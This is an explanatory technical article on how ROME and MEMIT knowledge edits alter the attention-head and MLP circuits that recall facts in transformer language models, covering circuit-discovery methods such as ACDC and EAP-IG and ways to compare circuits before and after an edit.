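# How locate-then-edit knowledge edits change the circuits that recall facts in language models

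## How a model recalls a fact and how an edit changes it

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A developer might want a model to name a new head of government, and a researcher might plant a false statement to learn how the model stores true ones. Locate-then-edit methods, one family of these techniques, look for the layers that seem to store a fact and then change the weights of those layers directly. Two papers introduced the two main examples. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) followed with MEMIT, which changes thousands at once.

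Both methods treat a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. An edit replaces the old object o with a new object o*, as in (Eiffel Tower, located in city, Paris → Rome). It changes weights in a few feed-forward layers, but the model's answer also depends on many other components throughout the network. The model's answers to reworded questions, or to other questions about the same subject, depend on how those unchanged components process the new fact.

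### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The official language of France is" as its running example. The subject is France, the relation is "official language", and the object is "French". The two positions that matter most in what follows are "France", the last (and here only) subject token, and "is", the final token, from which the model predicts the answer.

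At each position the model carries a vector. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds two terms to it:

xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

Here xᵢˡ is the vector at position i after layer l, aᵢˡ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and mᵢˡ is the output of its MLP, the feed-forward sublayer. This running sum is the residual stream. Components only add to it, so a later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding a vector that points the opposite way. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

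Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights by comparing a query vector with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. It then adds the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions to the residual stream. Separate weight matrices determine where a head attends and what it writes. Because a head cannot attend to later positions, it can carry information from "France" to a later "is", but not back.

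An MLP works on one position at a time. Its first matrix and a nonlinearity turn the incoming vector into activations, and its second matrix, W, maps them back into the residual stream. ROME and MEMIT change only W.

Because the residual stream is a sum and the last step is close to linear, researchers can examine the computation before it finishes. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix and treats the result as an early prediction. Multiplying the output of a single attention head or MLP by the same matrix gives that component's contribution to the score of a given answer. To test whether a component causally affects the prediction, researchers ablate it by setting its output to zero or to an average, then record how the prediction changes.

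### Three steps of recall

Most later work starts from the account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). In this account, when the model processes the French prompt, early MLPs add information about France to the vector at "France". Attention brings the relation, "official language", to the final token. Heads in the upper layers then attend from the final token to "France" and extract "French".

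Geva and colleagues tested two models, the 48-layer version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and the 28-layer GPT-J with 6 billion, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked the final token from attending to chosen positions, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured the probability of the answer. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, but at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence.

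When the logit lens was applied at the subject position in the upper layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a far larger share than at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Zeroing the early MLP outputs at the subject position, ten layers at a time, reduced this share by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. The MLPs therefore add most of this subject-related information, which is the part of the account that locate-then-edit methods rely on.

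For the last step, Geva and colleagues counted an extraction when the top token in an attention layer's output at the final position matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. When they read the subject vector itself through the logit lens at these extractions, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads promote it over many other candidates. Feeding the attention layers early, unenriched subject vectors lowered the extraction rate by up to half, which shows that extraction also depends on the enrichment.

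For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights already mapped a subject token to the answer. Part of the association between subject and object therefore seems to be stored in attention parameters, which ROME and MEMIT do not change.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. The logit lens only approximates what a vector encodes, especially in early layers, and information can bypass a blocked connection by crossing at a lower layer. The roles of MLPs and attention also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but found factual associations more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. Most of the editing results discussed here come from GPT-style models, where the evidence for the MLP account is strongest.

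### Mover, relation and mixture heads

Yao and colleagues extracted knowledge circuits, which are small subgraphs of attention heads, MLPs and connections that approximately suffice to recall a fact. In GPT-2 medium's circuit for the French prompt, head 7 of layer 14 attends from "is" to "France", and its output already contains "French". Head 13 of the same layer attends to the relation words and writes tokens such as "language". Both heads feed the MLP of layer 17, after which "French" is the top token in the residual stream at the final position. Later heads, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, raise its probability further.

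These two heads illustrate the main types. At the final token, a mover head reads from the subject and writes information about it; other papers call it an extraction head or a subject head. A relation head reads from the relation words and promotes answers of the type that fits the relation. A mixture head does both. When Yao and colleagues ablated the mover head, the probabilities of answers of the right type but for the wrong country, "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", rose. When they ablated the relation head, the probabilities of filler words such as "a" and "that" rose instead.

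Researchers disagree about what information a mover head carries to the final token. In earlier work on tasks such as naming capital cities, Lv and colleagues and Merullo and colleagues argued that it copies the subject, such as "France", and that a later MLP converts the subject into the answer. Yao and colleagues found that the probability of "France" at the final token was close to zero in every layer of their example, and concluded that the head extracts the answer at the subject position. They also found that the rank of the answer improved gradually through the early and middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues had concluded that extraction happens in late layers.

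Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, proposed that recall is additive. Several independent mechanisms each raise the scores of the correct answer and various wrong ones, and the correct answer gets the highest score because all of them raise it. For example, suppose the mover heads add 2 to "French" and 2 to "Paris", since both belong to France, and the relation heads add 2 to "French" and 2 to "German", since both are languages. "French" ends with 4 and the other two with 2 each, although neither group of heads could have picked it out alone.

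To test the account, Chughtai and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and a small handwritten set of facts whose correct answers ranked among the model's top ten predictions. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its contribution into a part from the subject tokens and a part from the relation tokens. They classed a head as a subject head for a given relation if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, and as a relation head if the reverse was true. They classed the rest as mixed.

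Subject heads raised the scores of attributes of the subject even when the prompt didn't ask for them. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head associated with sports still raised the score of "basketball" considerably. Relation heads raised the scores of many countries or many sports, largely regardless of the subject, and replacing the activations of the top few relation heads did not lower performance on average. Like relation heads, the MLPs at the final token raised the scores of the whole class of suitable answers without favoring the correct one.

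The ten-to-one rule is a convention, and its boundaries are unclear for mixed heads. The part of their output that comes from relation tokens often favors the correct answer too, because information about the subject has already spread to those tokens. Chughtai and colleagues did not study that spread rigorously. Because the classes depend on measured contributions, an edit that greatly increases the contribution from the subject position could also move a mixed head into the subject class without changing the head's weights.

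If heads extract selectively, as in the three-step account, a new object stored for one relation should appear in the output only when the prompt asks for that relation. If mover heads instead write whatever they find at the subject, as in the additive account, the new object's score rises on every question about that subject, and the model gives it as the answer whenever the increase is large enough.

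### The ROME edit, step by step

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored single internal states to their clean values and measured how much of the answer's probability each one recovered. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name.

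ROME treats the second MLP matrix W as an associative memory that returns a stored value vector v when given the matching key vector k, so that Wk ≈ v. An edit inserts one new key-value pair, k* and v*.

The key k* represents the subject and contains nothing specific to the relation. To compute it, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject's name, each with a different random beginning, and average the activations that enter W at the last subject token.

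The value v* represents the new fact. Gradient descent searches for a vector that can replace the MLP's output at the last subject token and make the model predict o* for the edit prompt, while the rest of the model stays unchanged. The loss has two terms. The first is the negative log-probability of o*, averaged over random prefixes to the prompt. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, computed on the prompt "{subject} is a". It penalizes changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

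What remains is to find a new matrix W' that returns v* for k* while disturbing the existing memories as little as possible. Collect the existing keys as columns of a matrix K and their values as columns of V. The problem is to minimize ‖W'K − V‖² subject to W'k* = v*. Write C = KKᵀ, which in practice Meng and colleagues estimate from the activations on a sample of Wikipedia text. If the old W was already the best fit, then WC = VKᵀ. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives

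W'C − VKᵀ = Λ(k*)ᵀ

for some vector Λ that enforces the constraint. Substituting WC for VKᵀ and multiplying by C⁻¹ from the right gives the update:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k* and demanding that the result equal v* fixes Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the edit requires and the value the old matrix returns. The added term is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

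A two-dimensional example illustrates the formula. Let W be the identity matrix, and let the memory hold the key (1, 0) twice and the key (0, 1) once, so that C is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. Let k* = (2, 1) and v* = (2, 4).

- C⁻¹k* = (1, 1), and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 2 + 1 = 3.
- Wk* = (2, 1), so the gap v* − Wk* is (0, 3) and Λ = (0, 1).
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), so W' has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 2).
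- W'k* = (2, 2 + 2) = (2, 4), which is v*.

The example also shows how an edit can affect other keys. The output for the key (1, −1) stays at (1, −1) because the key's dot product with C⁻¹k* is zero, but the output for the key (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Any input whose key has a nonzero dot product with C⁻¹k* receives some of the new value, even if the input is about a different subject. The factor C⁻¹ limits this effect by making the change smaller in directions that existing keys use heavily. In the example, the summed squared change in the outputs for the three stored keys is 3, compared with 3.24 for an update along k* without C⁻¹.

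### How MEMIT spreads the change

ROME edits a single layer, while MEMIT spreads the change over a range of layers that causal tracing identifies as important (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, Meng and colleagues first use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the model predict o* when added to the residual stream at the last subject token in the last of these layers. The target vector z is the original state plus this added vector.

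The algorithm then edits the layers from lowest to highest. At each layer, it divides the remaining difference between the current state and z by the number of layers left, then changes that layer's W so that the MLP adds this share. Layer 3 adds a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. The algorithm recomputes the activations after each layer because changing a lower layer alters the inputs to the higher ones.

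Within a layer the update for many facts at once is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the changes in output that the layer should produce for them, and C₀ plays the role of C, scaled by a factor that sets how much the old memories weigh against the new. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal of preserving old associations while memorizing new ones, and they differ in how strictly they enforce the second part. ROME demands W'k* = v* exactly. MEMIT only minimizes the squared error.

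For a single fact, the difference depends on q = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*. ROME divides the gap by q and closes it completely. If C₀ = C, the MEMIT formula divides the gap by 1 + q and closes only the fraction q/(1 + q). In the example above, q is 3, so a single-layer MEMIT update would close three quarters of the gap and return (2, 3.25), where ROME returns (2, 4).

### What an edit leaves alone

Neither method changes an attention head's query, key, value or output weights, so an edit can change a head's behavior only by changing its inputs. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits to GPT-2 XL generalize best at layer 18. After an edit there, all heads up to and including layer 18 produce exactly the same output on a given text as before, because nothing upstream of them has changed.

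An edit can affect an attention head in a higher layer in several ways. It may change the value vector at the last subject token, so that the head writes something different without changing where it attends. Attention maps alone would not show this effect. The edit may also change the key vector at that token, which makes the head attend more or less to the subject. If heads in the layers between have already carried some of the change to the final token, the head's query there may differ as well.

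Ordinary training can change both enrichment and extraction. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked knowledge circuits in GPT-2, Llama and Phi models during continued pre-training on invented biographies. The middle and deeper layers developed the extraction function first, and the lower layers enriched their representations afterwards. A locate-then-edit method changes only enrichment and relies on the extraction heads the model already has.

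### Measuring an edit on CounterFact

The standard test set is CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to which the model assigns a low probability before the edit, along with two paraphrases of the edit prompt, ten neighborhood prompts and three prompts for generating free text. The neighborhood prompts test the same relation for other subjects that share the edited subject's original object. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a neighborhood prompt would test the location of another Paris landmark. Four scores summarize the results.

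- Efficacy score (ES), or edit success: the share of edits after which P(o*) > P(o) on the edit prompt.
- Paraphrase score (PS), or paraphrase generalization: the same share on the rewordings.
- Neighborhood score (NS), or specificity: the share of neighborhood prompts on which P(o) > P(o*), so that the correct object still wins.
- Score (S): the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value pulls down sharply.

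Two more measures use the free text. One drops when the text becomes repetitive, and the other compares the text with reference texts about subjects that really have the property o*.

The table below shows the results that established ROME and MEMIT, which are now of historical interest. The single-edit rows come from the ROME paper, and the rows for 10,000 edits and for unedited GPT-J come from the MEMIT paper.

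| Model and method | Edits in the model | ES | PS | NS | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

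These scores compare the probabilities of only two objects, so an edit can count as a success even if o* isn't the model's top answer. Rewording the prompt also weakens an edit much more than PS shows. In the ROME paper's results for GPT-2 XL, the success rate falls only from 100.0 on the edit prompt to 96.4 on paraphrases, but the average difference between the two probabilities falls from 97.9 points to 62.7.

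CounterFact also does not score a model on other relations of the edited subject. Its neighborhood prompts test the same relation with different subjects. Multi-hop questions, which chain the edited fact to another, need separate benchmarks.

### Two hypotheses

The information an edit writes at the last subject token can reach the final token only through attention heads. Researchers therefore all agree that heads carry the new answer, but they disagree about how.

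One hypothesis is that the existing retrieval circuit still works as before but retrieves a new answer. The enriched subject vector holds o* instead of o, the same mover heads extract it, and the relation heads still determine whether it fits the relation in the prompt. The other hypothesis is that the edit overrides the circuit. It writes a signal for o* so strong that the model outputs o* almost regardless of what the relation heads contribute, though the old association may remain in the model.

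Early work offered support for both. Yao and colleagues describe mover heads that pick up the edited information after a ROME edit, but also suggest that edits may leave storage unchanged and "merely add signals into the knowledge circuits". Chughtai and colleagues mention Thibodeau's 2022 criticism that ROME may only be introducing a "loud" fact.

The algebra does not determine whether gradient descent finds a v* whose effect depends on the relation in the prompt or one that promotes o* regardless of the relation. The search for v* rewards a high probability of o* on prompts for one relation and limits changes to the model's output only on the prompt "{subject} is a". The loss does not penalize o* as the answer to other questions about the subject, and the key k* is the same for all of them.

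High paraphrase scores do not distinguish the two hypotheses either. Both predict high scores, because a reworded question still contains the subject and is still about the edited relation. They differ on questions about the subject's other relations. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should still name the tower's architect correctly if the edit supplies an answer to the existing route. If the edit overrides the route, "Rome" should appear in that answer too.

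## Comparing circuits before and after an edit

To test the two hypotheses, researchers need to know which components produce the answer before and after an edit. A ROME or MEMIT edit neither adds nor removes components, so researchers can extract a circuit from each version of the model and compare the two. If the new answer depends on the same heads as the old one, connected in the same way, the edit probably uses the existing route. If it depends on other connections, or on much stronger signals, the edit probably overrides that route. However, the comparison depends on the accuracy of both circuits, and the methods for finding circuits have known errors.

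### The model as a graph

Every component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream, so researchers can draw the computation as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. Yao and colleagues used the token embeddings, each attention head, each MLP and the final output as nodes. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so no edges connect them.

Ablating an edge is a more specific test than ablating a node. Removing the edge from a mover head to a later MLP keeps the head's output from that MLP alone, whereas removing the head keeps its output from everything downstream.

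This graph has one node per component for all token positions, so the layer 17 MLP at "France" and the same MLP at "is" count as one node. An edit acts at the last subject token. It could change what an MLP does there without changing what it does at the final token, and the circuit would not show where the change happened. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that a graph can instead have a separate node for each position, but it is then much larger.

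### Pruning the graph with ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated a search that researchers had previously done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes from the output to the input.
2. At each node, ablate one incoming edge and run the model on a set of prompts.
3. If the output gets worse by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
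4. Test the next edge in the graph that remains.

In the original version, ablating an edge means replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, which has the same form but a different answer. The algorithm measures the damage as the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the pruned graph. Yao and colleagues kept the search but set each ablated edge to zero, and they scored only the probability of the correct object:

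S(e) = log p(o | s, r) − log p₋ₑ(o | s, r)

Here p₋ₑ is the probability of o after removing edge e. The method deletes the edge if S(e) < τ. With τ = 0.01, it deletes any edge whose removal lowers the probability of o by less than about 1% of its value. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 for different kinds of knowledge. Computing one circuit in GPT-2 medium took one to two days.

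The search deletes any edge that lowers the probability of o, because such an edge has a negative S(e), which is always below τ. The resulting circuit contains the components that support an answer but omits those that suppress it. A search based on KL divergence is more likely to keep the suppressing components, because removing them also shifts the model's output. Circuits built with S(e) therefore can't show whether an edited model actively suppresses the old object.

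The order of the tests can matter too. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. The search deletes the first one it tests, because the second makes up for the loss, and then keeps the second. Two circuits could therefore differ at that point even though the model's computation was the same. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case. They also found ACDC very sensitive to the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. At its best, ACDC was precise. For a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

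### How well the circuits stand alone

A circuit that explains recall should recall facts without the rest of the model. Yao and colleagues built one circuit per relation, using validation facts for which GPT-2 medium already ranked the correct answer among its top ten predictions. They then ran each circuit alone on those facts and on a separate test set. Their metric, Hit@10, is the share of facts for which the correct object ranks among the top ten predictions.

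| Relation | Edges | Validation: model | Validation: circuit | Test: model | Test: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark to country | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit to inside color | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Mean of 14 relations | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

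The circuits used less than 10% of the model's edges, and random connected circuits of the same size scored 0 on the test facts of every relation, so the search clearly finds edges that matter. But results vary widely between relations, which the means don't show. The fruit circuit loses most of the full model's performance, while the language circuit does far better than the full model on test facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components lowers the full model's performance. The pruning rule also makes such gains more likely, because it deletes edges that lower the probability of the correct answer.

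Hit@10 is also a lenient measure. A circuit's relation heads alone could bring "French" into the top ten by promoting languages in general. After an edit, the old and new objects could both be in the top ten, so comparing the circuits before and after requires checking which object ranks higher.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a more exact test. A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way on the task when every edge outside the circuit carries activations from a corrupted prompt. Let b be the full model's score on the clean prompts, b′ its score on the corrupted ones, and m the circuit's score. Normalized faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), which is 1 when the circuit's score equals the model's score on clean prompts and 0 when it equals the model's score on corrupted ones. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, because it may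 lack components that normally lower the score.

### A cheaper method: EAP-IG

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together from gradients. It compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one, such as the French prompt with another country in place of France. For an edge from u to v, the estimated change in the loss L is

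(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this approximation recovered known circuits better on average than the existing methods, including ACDC.

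The estimate fails when the loss is flat at the clean prompt. Suppose the model's score equals an activation x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and that x is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the activation lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP estimates the edge's importance as zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

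(z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))

where z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is now the number of steps. In the example, five steps put x at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient of the score is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, an average of 0.4. Multiplied by the difference of −2, this gives −0.8, close to the true change of −1. Five steps also sufficed for Hanna and colleagues in practice, so the method needs only a handful of backward passes, however many edges the model has.

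Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. EAP-IG did not have this advantage when the model had to name who received an object in a short story. On that task, both gradient methods leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on direct patching passed 0.8.

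The direction of patching affects what researchers can conclude. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used EAP-IG to study how GPT-Neo 125M recites passages from its training data. They searched for the smallest circuits with at least 85% faithfulness, which needed no more than 5% of the edges. They patched corrupted activations into a clean run to find the components the behavior needs, and clean activations into a corrupted run to find the components that can restore it.

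Both tests also work for edits, with the edited and unedited models replacing the two prompts. A mover head's output in the edited model is sufficient for the edit if copying it into the unedited model makes that model predict the new object. It is necessary if replacing it with the same head's output from the unedited model stops the edited model from predicting the new object. Both models get the same prompt, so researchers don't have to design a corrupted version.

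### How far to trust the rankings

Attribution patching is least accurate on factual recall, the kind of task that matters here. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared its estimates with the true effects of patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the range of true effects, was 15–22% when the task was identifying a recipient and 42–69% when it was factual recall.

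On factual recall, integrated gradients lowered the error only somewhat, from 52% to 41% in Gemma-2-2B and from 69% to 64% in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang interpolated the activation of one head at a time, whereas EAP-IG interpolates the input embeddings, so these figures do not directly measure EAP-IG's error. They do suggest that a few extra gradient steps will not make factual-recall scores exact.

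The estimated rankings are more accurate than the scores themselves, but they still contain errors. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects (1 means identical order) ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2's recipient circuit, the head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th in the estimates, so a top-20 cutoff would have excluded it.

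Most of the error comes from nonlinear responses in the layers after the patched component. Zhang and Wang therefore propose a warning score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

where δ is the change in activation, H the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, and Δ̂ the attribution estimate. R compares the largest neglected term with the estimate itself. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of R > 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. For a study of editing, attribution scores are thus useful for making a shortlist. An edge that appears in only one of the two circuits needs a direct ablation in both models before anyone treats it as an effect of the edit.

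The circuit found can also depend on the choice of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that circuits found with one sentence template do not always carry over to paraphrases, and that different corrupted prompts for the same task can yield different circuits. The paper's method needs no corrupted prompts. It averages gradients over paraphrases and looks for directions that the examples of a task share. It matched or beat the EAP methods in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. However, it ranks heads and MLP matrices, not the edges between them, so it would miss a change in how the same components connect.

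### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is intersection over union (IoU), the number of elements they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Researchers compute it separately for nodes and edges.

In an invented example, two circuits each contain the token embeddings (E), an early MLP (M5), a mover head (A), a relation head (B), a later MLP (M17) and the output (O).

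- Before the edit: E→M5, M5→A, E→B, A→M17, B→M17, M17→O.
- After the edit: E→M5, M5→A, M5→B, M5→M17, A→O, B→O, M17→O.

The circuits share all six nodes, so the node IoU is 6/6 = 1. They share three of the ten distinct edges (E→M5, M5→A and M17→O), so the edge IoU is 0.3. Before the edit, M17 combines the outputs of the two heads. Afterwards, both heads write straight to the output. This change affects only the edges, so it can't be seen by comparing lists of nodes.

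Yao and colleagues, who compared one-step with two-step questions, divided the number of shared elements by the size of one circuit. For the edges in this example, dividing by the size of the earlier circuit gives 3/6 = 0.5, and dividing by the size of the later one gives 3/7 ≈ 0.43. Overlap figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

An overlap score can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks, almost every pair had a node IoU of at least 0.25, while edge IoU was often only 0.05–0.15. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same whichever circuit is compared to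 the other, so it could not have predicted this difference.

Researchers can apply the same cross-test to an edit by taking the circuit from the unedited model, ablating everything else in the edited model, and checking whether the remaining edges still produce the new object. If they do, the old circuit is sufficient for the edit, regardless of how much it overlaps with the edited model's circuit. A fair baseline for that overlap would be the overlap between two circuits for the same fact in the unedited model, built from different paraphrases. If an edit changes the circuit no more than rewording the prompt does, it has left the circuit's structure largely unchanged.

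Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the threshold τ by keeping a score for every edge and computing the rank correlation between two full sets of scores. Sorting circuits into groups still requires a cutoff. On 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, all the circuits fell into one group when the required correlation was 0.4, but most of the separate groups appeared as it rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Rank correlation also does not measure the size of effects, which matters for editing. If an edit made every edge's effect five times as large, the ranks would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, even though the override hypothesis predicts signals that are too strong.

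### What can distort the comparison

The first difficulty is that the edit changes the model's answer. The circuit from the unedited model explains how it produces the original object o, and the circuit from the edited model explains how it produces the new object o*. Some edges would differ between circuits for two objects even without an edit, because the heads that promote "Paris" may differ from those that promote "Rome".

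Searching the unedited model for a circuit for o* does not solve the problem, because that model does not recall o*. In the ROME edit that Yao and colleagues examined most closely, the new object was "Intel", and its probability before the edit was nearly zero. The scoring rule would still return a graph. If removing an edge cuts the probability of o* from two in a million to one in a million, the edge scores S(e) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. That is far above any of the thresholds they used, although the edge does not affect the model's answer.

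A better reference is a true fact with the same relation and the same object. For an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, researchers could compare the edited circuit with the unedited model's circuit for the Colosseum. Both circuits produce "Rome" in answer to a question about location. Researchers can also use the difference between the scores of the new object o* and the original object o as a single measure for both models.

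Zero ablation can itself introduce errors. Components rarely receive an input with one term missing, so a model can fail after the removal of an edge that carries no relevant information. Hanna and colleagues cite this as a reason to use averages or activations from corrupted prompts instead. The problem may be worse in edited models. A normalization step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component reads it, so if the edit has added a very large vector, removing that vector magnifies everything that remains. Zero ablation sometimes works better, however. On two small artificial transformers with known algorithms, Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC performed poorly with corrupted activations but recovered one of the circuits perfectly with zeros.

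Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They distinguished a layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the answer's score, from its total effect, which includes how later layers respond to its removal. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

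A mover head that adds 10 to the score of o* might therefore seem to add only 3 when researchers ablate it. ACDC would underestimate the head's effect, and could remove it from the circuit if the compensation were complete. If ablating one head fails to remove an edit, that is weak evidence that the head does not carry it. Researchers can learn more by also recording what the later heads write after the ablation. Backup heads that restore o* are probably reading the edited subject too, while heads that restore o would suggest that a copy of the old fact survives.

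The logit lens has the opposite weakness because it measures only direct effects. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct ones. These layers matter because later components use their outputs. MEMIT edits early layers of GPT-J, so the logit lens may show little trace of o* there even when the edit works perfectly.

In some models, even a strong reading at one layer may not last. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighboring layers averaged about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, and the reversal grew with the size of the previous layer's output. A layer above an edit might therefore cancel part of it. GPT-2 and Phi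 did not show this pattern, so the problem does not affect the GPT-2 circuits of Yao and colleagues, but it limits how far their readings generalize to newer models.

### Criteria for deciding between the hypotheses

Four measurements can distinguish an edit that uses the existing route from one that overrides it.

| Measurement | Existing route | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that add most to o* | Those that retrieve o* for subjects of which it is true | Many heads that attend to the subject, whatever their usual relation |
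| Ablating the usual heads | o* loses its lead over o | o* keeps its lead through other paths |
| Size of the edited signal | Within the range for true facts | Far above that range |
| Further questions | Answers change only where the new fact matters | o* appears as the answer to unrelated questions |

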